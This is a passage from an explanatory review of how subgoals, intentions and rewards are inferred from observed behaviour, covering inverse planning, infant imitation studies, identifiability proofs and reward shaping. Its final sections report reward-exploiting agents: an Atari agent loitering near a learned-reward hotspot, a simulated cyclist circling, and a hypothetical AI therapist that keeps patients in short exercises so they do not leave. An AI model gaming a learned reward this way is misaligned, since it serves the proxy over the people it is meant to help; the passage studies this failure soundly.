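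The boundaries people inferred also influenced their judgments about causes. Participants rated the four true actions as somewhat more likely to cause the sound than other silent sequences, although the sound had never followed any of them. The joint model predicts this mutual influence, while models that infer boundaries and causes separately don't. A simpler explanation for the ratings is that people may give familiar sequences slightly higher ratings on any question.

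### Detours and the warehouse

People can understand an action they see only once, which repetition can't explain. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind or just finished an errand, such as mailing a letter. To choose between such explanations, people need an idea of what a sensible person would do to reach each goal. They propose that observers expect actions to be approximately efficient and use this expectation to infer the goal from the action. Their model assumes softmax choice, as much of inverse reinforcement learning does.

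Even babies seem to expect agents to act efficiently. In a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues, 12-month-olds watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. After the researchers removed the barrier, the babies looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it took the new, straight path. According to Baker and colleagues, babies who know any two of the environment, the action and the goal can infer the third.

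So a detour can reveal a subgoal. Nakahashi and colleagues studied such inferences in a simulated warehouse, where workers collected items and took them to one of three destinations. The nine items were in three rows, and a worker could take at most one from each row. Each job had one or more hidden lists of one to three items, and the worker followed one list on each trip.

Workers could also pick up items not on the list, as long as this added no steps, so passing an item was weak evidence that the worker needed it. The 29 participants first practiced a job to learn these rules. They then saw 22 jobs, each with eight recorded paths, and had to work out how many lists there were and which items were on each.

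The model treats the items on a list as a sequence of subgoals $g_1,\dots,g_M$. If a path reaches them in order, its probability is

$$P(s\mid g)=\prod_{m=1}^{M}\ \prod_{t\in\text{leg }m}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,g_m)$$

where leg $m$ is the part of the path that leads to $g_m$. A path that misses any item on the list has probability zero. The softmax model gives the probability of each step, with $\beta=6$ and a cost of 2 per step. With these numbers, a sidestep that the worker has to reverse wastes two steps and costs 4 points, which makes it $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, times less likely than an efficient step. A single detour is thus nearly conclusive evidence that the worker wanted something along the way.

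A *Dirichlet process*, the distribution behind the Chinese restaurant process, determines the number of lists. Nakahashi and colleagues set its concentration to 0.015, so after one path, the prior probability that the next path follows a new list is only about 1.5%. The model adds another list only when the existing ones explain the path very badly.

They compared the model with three simpler ones by correlating each model's predictions with the proportion of participants who chose each list:

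| Model | How it judges a list | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process | Explains all eight paths together with as few lists as possible | 0.973 |
| Independent | Uses the same planning model but explains each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | Takes the longest list that fits each path | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts the proportion of paths that fit the list | 0.267 |

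In one job, every path passed item 5 as well as other items. People and the full model inferred that the list contained only item 5, because the workers repeatedly left the shortest route to reach it. The other models inferred more lists than necessary.

Some jobs had no detours, so every path to the destination was efficient. In one of these jobs, part of the task was to identify two lists, one with only item 1 and one with only item 3. People and the full model both found the two lists, which they could do only by judging whether the workers had passed the same items too often for coincidence.

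Suppose a worker can choose among three equally short routes, each passing a different item. Taking the route past item 1 is three times as likely if item 1 is on the list as if the worker chose at random. If eight workers all take that route, the ratio is $3^8=6{,}561$. If some of them pass item 1 and the rest pass item 3, the evidence is weaker, because eight random choices would all avoid item 2 about 4% of the time. The independent model can't use such evidence well because it never compares one path with another.

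The correlation of 0.973 is impressive, but the task made it easier to achieve. Participants learned in training that workers followed lists and collected extra items only when this took no additional steps, which are the model's main assumptions. In a real kitchen, an observer would have to guess these rules as well as the list. Participants also agreed about most lists, so the correlation mainly shows that the model chose the same lists as people. It is weaker evidence of how well the model captures their uncertainty.

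Nakahashi and colleagues also point out that the probability of choosing a list in their model depends only on how often workers have used it, whereas a real person would consider how efficient it is compared with the alternatives too. Like RIR, the model can't infer a subgoal that the worker abandoned.

In a second experiment, a simulated helper watched a worker's first steps, inferred which items the worker needed and fetched one of them. A helper using the full model did almost as well as one that knew the true lists, after learning from only a few earlier paths.

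### Copying steps that serve no purpose

Someone learning from a demonstration has to decide which steps to copy. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether 14-month-olds use efficiency to decide. The babies watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the babies later used their own foreheads, compared with only 21% when she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers concluded that the babies inferred she must have had some reason to use her head when her hands were free, but had no better option when they were occupied.

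Other researchers have challenged this interpretation. Paulus and colleagues (2011) pointed out that babies need to support themselves with their hands to lean forward, and that the adult whose hands were free had placed hers on the table. After varying what the adult did with her hands, they concluded that babies copy movements they can match to their own. Beisert and colleagues (2012) suggested that the blanket had distracted the babies. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were in the two conditions, the results reversed. The head-touch experiment is therefore weak evidence that babies reason about efficiency when they imitate, although the experiments with animated shapes don't depend on what babies can physically copy.

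Older children often copy steps that are plainly unnecessary, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and children aged three to four how to get a reward from a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in another hole to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, both species copied both steps. When it was transparent, so that they could see the first step had no effect, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but the children still copied it.

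Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to stop children from copying unnecessary steps. They trained the children to point out such steps and later told them directly to leave these steps out, but the children still copied them on new objects. The researchers proposed that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary. Others, including Kenward and colleagues (2011), argue that children see the extra step as part of how one is supposed to do the task. If so, a child could know that the step has no physical effect and still have a reason to copy it.

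Over-imitation may also come from the same reasoning that observers use to infer a detour's purpose. An observer who assumes the adult is efficient and knowledgeable will conclude that an apparently useless step achieves something. This conclusion is wrong when the adult is following an experimenter's script, but it would often be right when the adult is demonstrating an unfamiliar tool.

If so, children should copy less when they have evidence that a step is unnecessary or that the demonstrator doesn't know how the object works. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, found both effects. Preschoolers watched an adult try sequences of actions on a toy that sometimes played music. For example, if squeezing, shaking and pulling starts the music, and knocking, shaking and pulling does too, the first action probably doesn't matter. Some children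 left out such actions and performed a shorter sequence they had never seen on its own. Children were more likely to copy the whole sequence when the adult acted as a teacher who knew the toy than when she said she didn't know how it worked, even though the evidence from the toy was the same.

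## Whether inferred subgoals match the demonstrator's intentions

A child who copies a useless step may be crediting the adult with an aim she didn't have. A program can make the same mistake, even when its decomposition fits the recording perfectly. (*Intention* again means what the demonstrator actually aims at.)

A decomposition may predict what the demonstrator does or help a learner without describing the demonstrator's own plan. Evidence that it predicts or helps is fairly easy to collect, and can be mistaken for evidence about the plan.

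Inferred subgoals can predict behavior well without matching the demonstrator's intentions, because different plans can lead to the same behavior. DDO found two different sets of options in the same two-room grid, depending on how training started. Inferred subgoals can also be useful without matching those intentions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, options improved imitation on simulated robots whose demonstrators had learned without them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much larger case, in which a reward inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers benefit from those routes even if none of them weighs roads the way the fitted reward does.

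Teaching a learner the demonstrator's actual subgoals can even slow its learning. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated agents learning to cross a grid of rooms. An agent given routines for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one without routines, but an agent given routines for reaching corners learned much more slowly. If a demonstrator navigated from corner to corner, teaching the correctly inferred subgoals would therefore slow a learner down.

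### Through the door to the desk

Suppose a wall with two doors separates a walker from a desk. The route through the left door takes 10 steps, and the route through the right takes 12. The walker uses the left door. One explanation is "aim for the desk", and another is "aim for the left door, then the desk".

If each step costs 1 and the walker follows the softmax model in choosing a route, the probability of the left door under the first explanation is

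$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{desk})=\frac{e^{-10\beta}}{e^{-10\beta}+e^{-12\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

With $\beta=1$ this is 0.88. Under "left door, then desk" it is 1, so the walk favors that explanation by a factor of only 1.14, which would raise a prior probability of 20% to 22%. With a single door in the wall, the factor would be 1 and the walk would leave the prior unchanged.

If the desk is moved so that the left route takes 12 steps and the right route 10, a walker who still uses the left door makes a two-step detour. A walker who wants only the desk would do this with probability 0.12, so the evidence for the door as a subgoal is 8.4 to 1, which raises its probability from 20% to 68%. The table shows how these figures depend on $\beta$.

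| $\beta$ | Left door on the shortest route: evidence, posterior | Left door as a two-step detour: evidence, posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 to 1, 25% | 3.7 to 1, 48% |
| 1 | 1.14 to 1, 22% | 8.4 to 1, 68% |
| 3 | 1.002 to 1, 20% | 404 to 1, 99% |

A careful walker's detour is therefore very informative about subgoals, while the same walker's shortest route provides almost no evidence about them. Recording more walks is of limited help. With $\beta=1$, ten independent walks along the shortest route would raise the probability from 20% to 47%, but a habit of using the left door would explain all ten equally well.

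The detour also doesn't show that the door was the subgoal. A water cooler just inside the door would explain the route equally well, as would anything else on the detour that isn't on the direct route.

### How many subgoals come out

The same arithmetic determines how finely a method divides a longer recording. Suppose a walk contains four detours that waste 2, 4, 6 and 10 steps, each with one direct alternative. A subgoal on a detour that wastes $w$ steps makes that part of the walk $1+e^{\beta w}$ times as likely. The table shows how many subgoals end up more probable than not.

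| Prior odds against each subgoal | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The same walk can therefore yield anywhere from zero to four subgoals, depending on two numbers that the analyst may have chosen before seeing it. The warehouse study used settings under which a single detour was nearly conclusive. Capping the number of labels has a similar effect, since a model limited to two subgoals cannot produce four. Sheng and colleagues set the number of PRISM's intentions before naming them.

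$\beta$ is hard to estimate from the walk alone, because a careful person with four errands and a careless person with none could both have taken it.

### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes, and the person's policy is $\pi=p(R)$. They assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, so further observation cannot help.

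If the demonstrator's rationality is unknown, any reward is compatible with the behavior, because some planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. This ambiguity is worse than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning because it remains however many environments we watch the demonstrator in. If the demonstrator is optimal, watching them in enough different environments can determine the reward, apart from its scale and a constant.

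A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. They then construct three absurd explanations that are all very short:

| Reward | Planner | What it implies about the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$ | Wants nothing and walks by reflex |
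| 1 for whatever action the person takes, 0 for others | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Wants each step for its own sake |
| −1 for whatever action the person takes, 0 for others | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Dislikes each step and always makes the worst choice |

The three pairs are short because each can be built from the simplest pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behavior. Running the planner $p$ on the reward $R$ gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three. Each is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair.

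A sensible explanation can be changed in the same way. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behavior stays the same and the program is barely longer. So the explanation that the demonstrator wants to reach the desk and plans well is about as simple as the explanation that they want to avoid the desk and plan perversely.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that human biases take a lot of detail to specify, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from errors. If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might not favor the absurd explanations, but it still would not rule them out. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in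 which the sensible explanation takes a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help.

### Adding assumptions about people

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think research should aim to find a minimal set of them.

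This reply works well against absurd explanations, such as that a surgeon hates finished sutures. Ruling these out only requires the assumption that people usually choose better actions over worse ones, which is already built into the softmax model. More plausible explanations are harder to tell apart. A walker who makes a detour may want something on the way, may be following a habit, or may not know about the other door. All of these are common, so general assumptions about people don't settle which one applies.

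Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make one such assumption explicit. The user declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return, and the method keeps every reward $r$ that respects all the limits:

$$\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under $r$. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. By the same reasoning, if we declare that the walker wastes at most one step, the two-step detour rules out "aim for the desk". If we allow two wasted steps, it doesn't. The guarantees require limits loose enough to keep the true reward in the set, so they depend on knowing something about the demonstrators already. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, and the researchers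 need further conditions to exclude it.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) review work by Skalse and Abate (2022), who showed that a wrong model of the demonstrator's behavior almost always leads to a wrong inferred reward. Hong and colleagues (2023) found that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the behavior model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

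### Behavior as a sign of a goal

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid choosing a behavior model. Their method, SRI, treats behavior as an indication of what someone wants, which need not be an attempt to achieve it. A person who points at a cup is not moving the cup, but the gesture shows which cup they mean. SRI needs a set of examples in which the reward behind the behavior is known. One network $f$ summarizes a group of recordings $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$, and another, $g$, uses the summary to predict the reward in any state $S$. Training minimizes the squared error:

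$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(S,f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N))-R(S)\big)^2\Big]$$

The known rewards provide the information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed was missing. If every demonstrator in the training data reaches for the mirror image of the position they want, the network can learn to reverse the direction. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions and with enough data, SRI's policies approach the best expected return that the behavior allows, provided new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training data.

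A test of SRI used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached toward the goal and never moved the object. A score of 1 meant that the object reached the goal, and 0 meant that it came no closer. Policies trained on SRI's rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Behavior cloning, GAIL and AIRL scored 0 or less, as one would expect of methods that imitate the demonstrated motion.

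The result depends on labeled data from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. In a harder test, where the arm circled around a wrong position, the score was only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labeled states per task. All the demonstrators were scripts. Human behavior is more varied, and someone would have to find out the true rewards behind it.

SRI also can't resolve the doorway example unless the training data do. Suppose that 20% of the training walkers who took the left door had a reward of 1 for passing through it, and the others had none. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then 0.2, so the proportion in the data serves as the prior. An experimenter could create labels by telling people to go to the desk, but would then know only their goal, not whether they aimed for the door on the way.

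### Which subgoals people set

Experiments on planning suggest that people use intermediate aims, and give some idea of which ones. Solway and colleagues propose that a good hierarchy makes the solutions to many tasks easy to find. They score a hierarchy by the fraction of its possible policies that solve all the tasks. Suppose two tasks share a stretch of four steps, with four possible actions at each step. Without a shared routine, the agent must make eight correct choices, and 1 in $4^8=65{,}536$ combinations is correct. With a routine for the stretch, it must get the four steps right once, then choose the routine in each task from five options (the four actions and the routine), so the fraction is 1 in $4^4\times5^2=6{,}400$. In maps with a bottleneck, the best hierarchy usually divides the map there.

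To test whether people do the same, the researchers taught 40 participants which of ten locations in an imaginary town were neighbors, without showing them a map. Every location had three neighbors, but two locations formed the only link between the halves of the town. When asked where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere, participants chose these two locations 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance. This shows that they had learned the layout, but it is weak evidence about how they planned, because a stop in the middle saves steps however a person plans.

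The other three experiments are more informative. In one, ten people named locations on the shortest route between two places, in any order, and tended to name the bottleneck first. In another, 21 people judged whether a given location was on the shortest route, and answered faster when it was the bottleneck. The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The best hierarchy divides the puzzle's states into regions by the position of the largest disk. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing between regions once and the other twice. Of the 24 people who favored one solution, 17 favored the single crossing. At least that many would do so by chance about 3% of the time.

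Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, start from the effort of planning. If each place offers three moves, there are $3^8=6{,}561$ sequences of eight steps to consider, but only $2\times3^4=162$ if one plans two legs of four steps separately. A subgoal off the direct route makes the journey longer, so it has to save more planning than it costs in walking. For a set of subgoals $Z$ and a final goal $g$, the value of being at $s$ is

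$$V(s)=\max_{z\in Z\cup\{g\}}\Big[-\mathbb{E}\big(\text{steps}+\text{search time from }s\text{ to }z\big)+V(z)\Big],\qquad V(g)=0$$

The best decomposition is the $Z$ with the highest average value over all the trips the planner might make. Which $Z$ is best depends on how the planner searches. A planner that wanders at random until it finds the goal can do worse with a subgoal, because it might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

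Correa and colleagues tested this with 806 people and 30 maps of eight places each. The places were arranged randomly on the screen so that distances gave no clues. Participants made 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones that evened out how often they visited each place. The researchers then asked about subgoals directly ("what location would you set as a subgoal?") and indirectly, by asking for a place to visit along the way. The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did.

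| Theory of which places people choose | Direct question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| On many shortest routes (betweenness) | 5,598 | 4,666 |
| Save the most planning, with a search that goes gradually deeper | 5,183 | 3,941 |
| Boundaries in Solway and colleagues' best hierarchy | 3,930 | 3,073 |
| Visited most often in the experiment | 3,223 | 2,673 |
| Save the most planning, with a random search | 687 | 1,822 |

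Betweenness predicted the answers best, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut for estimating how much computation planning takes. Exact betweenness would be too laborious to compute, since it requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places.

The connection between these answers and actual behavior was much weaker. The comparison used trips that had several equally short routes, where the participant took one of them and later answered a question about the trip. The participant's route passed through the place they named in answer to the direct question 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among the routes. That is about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The connection may be weak partly because participants were still learning the map during their trips and answered minutes afterward. The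 instructions also suggested setting subgoals, so the experiment can't show how often people would do so unprompted.

A preference for routes through central places does not prove that someone planned explicitly either. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to produce shortest routes on the same 30 maps. When several routes were equally short, the training data used each equally often. Yet the trained networks more often produced the routes through places with high betweenness, including on trips that were not in the training data. The effect was small but consistent, and it did not appear in networks trained on random walks. One type of network produced each route from start to finish, one place at a time, with no separate step for choosing a subgoal. People may well choose subgoals explicitly, but their routes would look much the same if they had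 only learned which places tend to be on the way.

### Checking a decomposition against the demonstrator

Researchers have four main ways to check an inferred decomposition, and each measures something different.

When the demonstrator is a script, researchers know the true subgoals. BNIRL recovered the right subgoals on the grid, and Shehab and colleagues' active method almost always found the right reward machines, while PRISM's result on the frustration counter was mixed. Such tests can expose a faulty algorithm. But researchers usually write the script to plan the way their method assumes, so passing is only weak evidence that the method can infer a person's subgoals.

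The task boundaries found by TSC and by Hu and colleagues' method match those marked by human annotators fairly well. But the annotators are onlookers who may not know why the demonstrator did something, and they often disagree with each other about surgical gestures.

Self-reports give more direct evidence of a demonstrator's plan. Asking during the task can capture a subgoal while the person is pursuing it, but Correa and colleagues avoided this because people might then head for whatever place they had just named. Asking afterward doesn't affect the behavior, but people may forget their subgoals or name ones that seem sensible in hindsight. The published experiments on BNIRL, DDO and PRISM did not use self-reports. Most of their demonstrators were programs or animals, and nobody asked the human ones about their subgoals. Akgun and colleagues' teachers marked keyframes as they demonstrated,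 which is a form of self-report, but the robot received those marks rather than inferring them.

An experimenter can test an inferred decomposition by changing the situation and checking whether the demonstrator behaves as it predicts. In the doorway example, one could open a third door that shortens the trip from 10 steps to 4. With $\beta=1$, a walker who wants only the desk would still use the left door about 0.25% of the time, so seeing the walker use it would favor a subgoal there by about 400 to 1, compared with 1.14 to 1 from the original walk. The walker might still be acting from habit or might not have noticed the new door, but the experimenter can point out the door and repeat the test.

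HIQL has come closest to passing a test of this kind, because the policies it found differed between mice with and without restricted water. But nobody moved the water port to see whether the inferred reward predicted where the mice would go next. Several methods in robotics, including SWIRL, have been tested in changed environments, but those experiments measured whether the learner succeeded, not what the demonstrator, whether a person or a program, would have done.

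### Plans or predictions

Some philosophers would say that these checks are meant to detect something that doesn't exist, because having an intention is just behaving in a way that the intention predicts better than any rival description does. One good reason to take this view seriously is that a person's own report is also behavior that needs interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions. Economists also infer preferences without access to anyone's inner plan. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their purchases and used them to predict the effects of taxes that Denmark had never tried. If two decompositions agreed on everything a person would do and say in every situation, it is hard to see what could make one of them wrong.

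A realist holds that a plan is a state inside the demonstrator that causes the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that supports this view. Alice, playing poker against Bob, calls. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want him to win, because she hopes to charm him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the stronger hand. A program for the first motive estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while a program for the second estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is low. Someone who could read the program could tell which motive she had, provided that its variables stood for what their names suggest. With a human brain, most of the problem is working out what the parts stand for.

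The realist can also cite evidence from outside the route, such as Solway and colleagues' finding that people recognized bottlenecks faster. Someone who defines intentions by prediction can accept this evidence too, by requiring a good description to predict response times as well. Both would therefore recommend many of the same experiments, but they would disagree about Li and McClelland's networks. If "heads for central places" turned out to be the best description of how a network behaves, the person who defines intentions by prediction would say the network has subgoals, while the realist would first want to find them inside it.

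## Telling instrumental subgoals from terminal goals

A demonstrator may pursue a correctly inferred subgoal for its own sake, as a *terminal goal*, or only because it leads to something else, as an *instrumental subgoal*. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

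Alice's choice looks the same in both cases. Even if she took a long detour to the greengrocer, we could infer only that she wanted vegetables, not why.

### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning terms, a terminal goal has its own reward, while an instrumental subgoal has value but no reward of its own. In the five-cell corridor with $\gamma=0.9$, the robot earns a reward only for reaching cell 5. Cell 4 has a value of 1 and cell 3 a value of 0.9 because the robot can expect that reward soon, and it heads for cell 4 only because cell 4 leads to cell 5.

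Many methods don't distinguish instrumental subgoals from terminal goals in their output. BNIRL, for example, assigns every subgoal the same constant reward, whether the demonstrator valued it for its own sake or only as a step toward another goal.

### Bonuses that leave no trace

One might hope that a demonstrator who gets something out of a subgoal would behave differently from one who doesn't. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this need not be so. They assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add a bonus to every step from $s$ to $s'$:

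$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

To see the effect, take the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right then gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Big[F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward with the bonus included, and its solution is $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The bonus therefore lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action and the differences between actions stay the same. A demonstrator who follows the softmax model therefore makes the same mistakes equally often with or without the bonus.

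For example, let cell 3 have a potential of 0.5 and every other cell 0. The robot gains 0.45 whenever it enters cell 3 and loses 0.5 whenever it leaves. In cell 3, the Q-value falls from 0.9 to 0.4 for stepping right and from 0.729 to 0.229 for stepping left. The difference between the two actions is 0.171 with or without the bonus, so no number of recordings would reveal it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The bonus works like a good first guess about where the reward is, so it is hard to regard as a new goal.

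A bonus that the robot keeps is different, because the robot can earn it repeatedly. If entering cell 3 earns 0.5 and leaving has no penalty, then from cell 3, stepping out and back in forever is worth 2.37, while walking to cell 5 is worth only 0.9. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

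Even this kind of bonus can stay hidden if it is small. With a bonus of 0.15, pacing around cell 3 is worth 0.71, so an optimal robot still walks straight to cell 5, as it would without the bonus. But in a ten-cell corridor with the reward in cell 10, walking to the end from cell 3 is worth only 0.53, so the robot paces instead, which reveals the bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) fully describes which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policies in a particular task.

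### Mistaking value for reward

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when a learner credits a state with reward because the state has value. They judge a policy by its average reward per step, and write $r_*$ for the best possible average. The relative value $V_*(s)$ is the total amount by which an optimal agent starting in $s$ can expect to exceed that average:

$$V_*(s)=\lim_{\gamma\to1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(S_t)-r_*\big)\ \Big|\ S_0=s\Big]$$

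A learned reward $\hat r$, the *proxy*, *conflates* reward and value if there are numbers $c>0$, $k$ and $0<\beta\le1$ such that

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

In this section, $\beta$ is this degree of conflation, not the softmax parameter. At $\beta=1$, the learner completely mistakes value for reward. The constants $c$ and $k$ only change the scale and the zero point, which don't affect the choice of policy.

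Their main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | True reward | Result of "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise no change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | $M$ | Common state |

The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal for any number of steps, but it always leaves the terminal goal after one step.

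Let $M=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns $20-1=19$ in 102 steps, or 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there has the worst average, −1 per step.

Relative to the common state, the terminal goal has a value of 19.8 and the instrumental goal 18.6. An agent at the instrumental goal has finished the long wait and is one step from the reward of 20, so it is almost as well off as an agent at the terminal goal, even though the state itself gives a reward of −1. The table shows what happens when the proxy includes some of this value (with $c=1$ and the common state at zero).

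| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward per step, round trips | Proxy reward per step, staying at the instrumental goal | True reward per step of the better-looking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | −1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 18.63 | −1 |

The error does no harm until its degree reaches about 0.061, when the agent switches to doing as badly as possible. For large $M$ and small $\epsilon$, this threshold is roughly $1/M+\epsilon$, so it falls as the terminal goal becomes more rewarding and harder to return to.

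The first theorem generalizes this result within the three-state example. For any positive degree of conflation, however small, there are a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ for which every proxy with at least that degree leads to the worst possible average. For a degree of 0.1, the proof requires $M$ above 900, although 20 was enough here.

Whether an error in the proxy misleads the agent also depends on $\epsilon$. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a proxy that is correct except for a reward of $M/20$ at the instrumental goal. With $M=20$, this reward misleads the agent only if $\epsilon$ is below 1/19. They draw the example with $\epsilon=1/15$, at which the reward would be harmless.

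### How learning from choices produces the error

The other two theorems concern a common way to learn rewards, in which people compare short clips of behavior. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But a person may also care where a clip ends. In chess, someone who only wants to win will often prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen.

If two clips start in the same state and last one step, the reward of the starting state cancels, and a person who looks ahead chooses according to the difference in value between the two final states. The standard method has no term for value, so it attributes the choice to a difference in reward. By the second theorem, if unlimited comparisons of this kind link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which means the method completely conflates reward with value.

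By the third theorem, this learned reward leads to the worst possible average in the three-state example whenever

$$M>\frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, the method fails for any $M$ above about 1.01. A round trip is worthwhile only when $M$ exceeds 1, so this covers almost every version of the example where the terminal goal is worth pursuing. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so they produce a mixture of reward and value instead.

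### Where the error is severe

According to Marklund and colleagues, the error is severe in environments where high-reward states are hard to visit often, but the agent can often visit high-value states whose own reward is well below average. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the therapist learns to treat each short success as rewarding, it gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

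They prove the theorems only for the three-state example and leave a more general result to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real cases, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

The best evidence that this happens outside the example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. Instead, it stayed at the top of the ladder, where the learned reward gave it credit for being close to success. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, so Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward also gave it credit for near misses, which is a different error.

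These cases fit the theory well, but Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent kept exploiting the learned reward only when they stopped collecting human feedback. People who were still comparing new clips could correct the reward as the agent began to exploit it.

### The case for rewarding means

Rewarding subgoals often helps a learner, as it helped the robot that learned a four-step task from one video. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simple, direct bonuses, which lack the guarantee that potential-based rewards provide.

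Potentials can also reward subgoals safely. Klassen describes a task from Ng and colleagues in which an agent has to collect four flags in order before going to a goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps in a direct trip to the goal, so if the estimate is 20 steps, each flag earns a bonus of 4. Because there is no discounting, the bonuses add up to the same total on every complete run and cannot favor a worse route.

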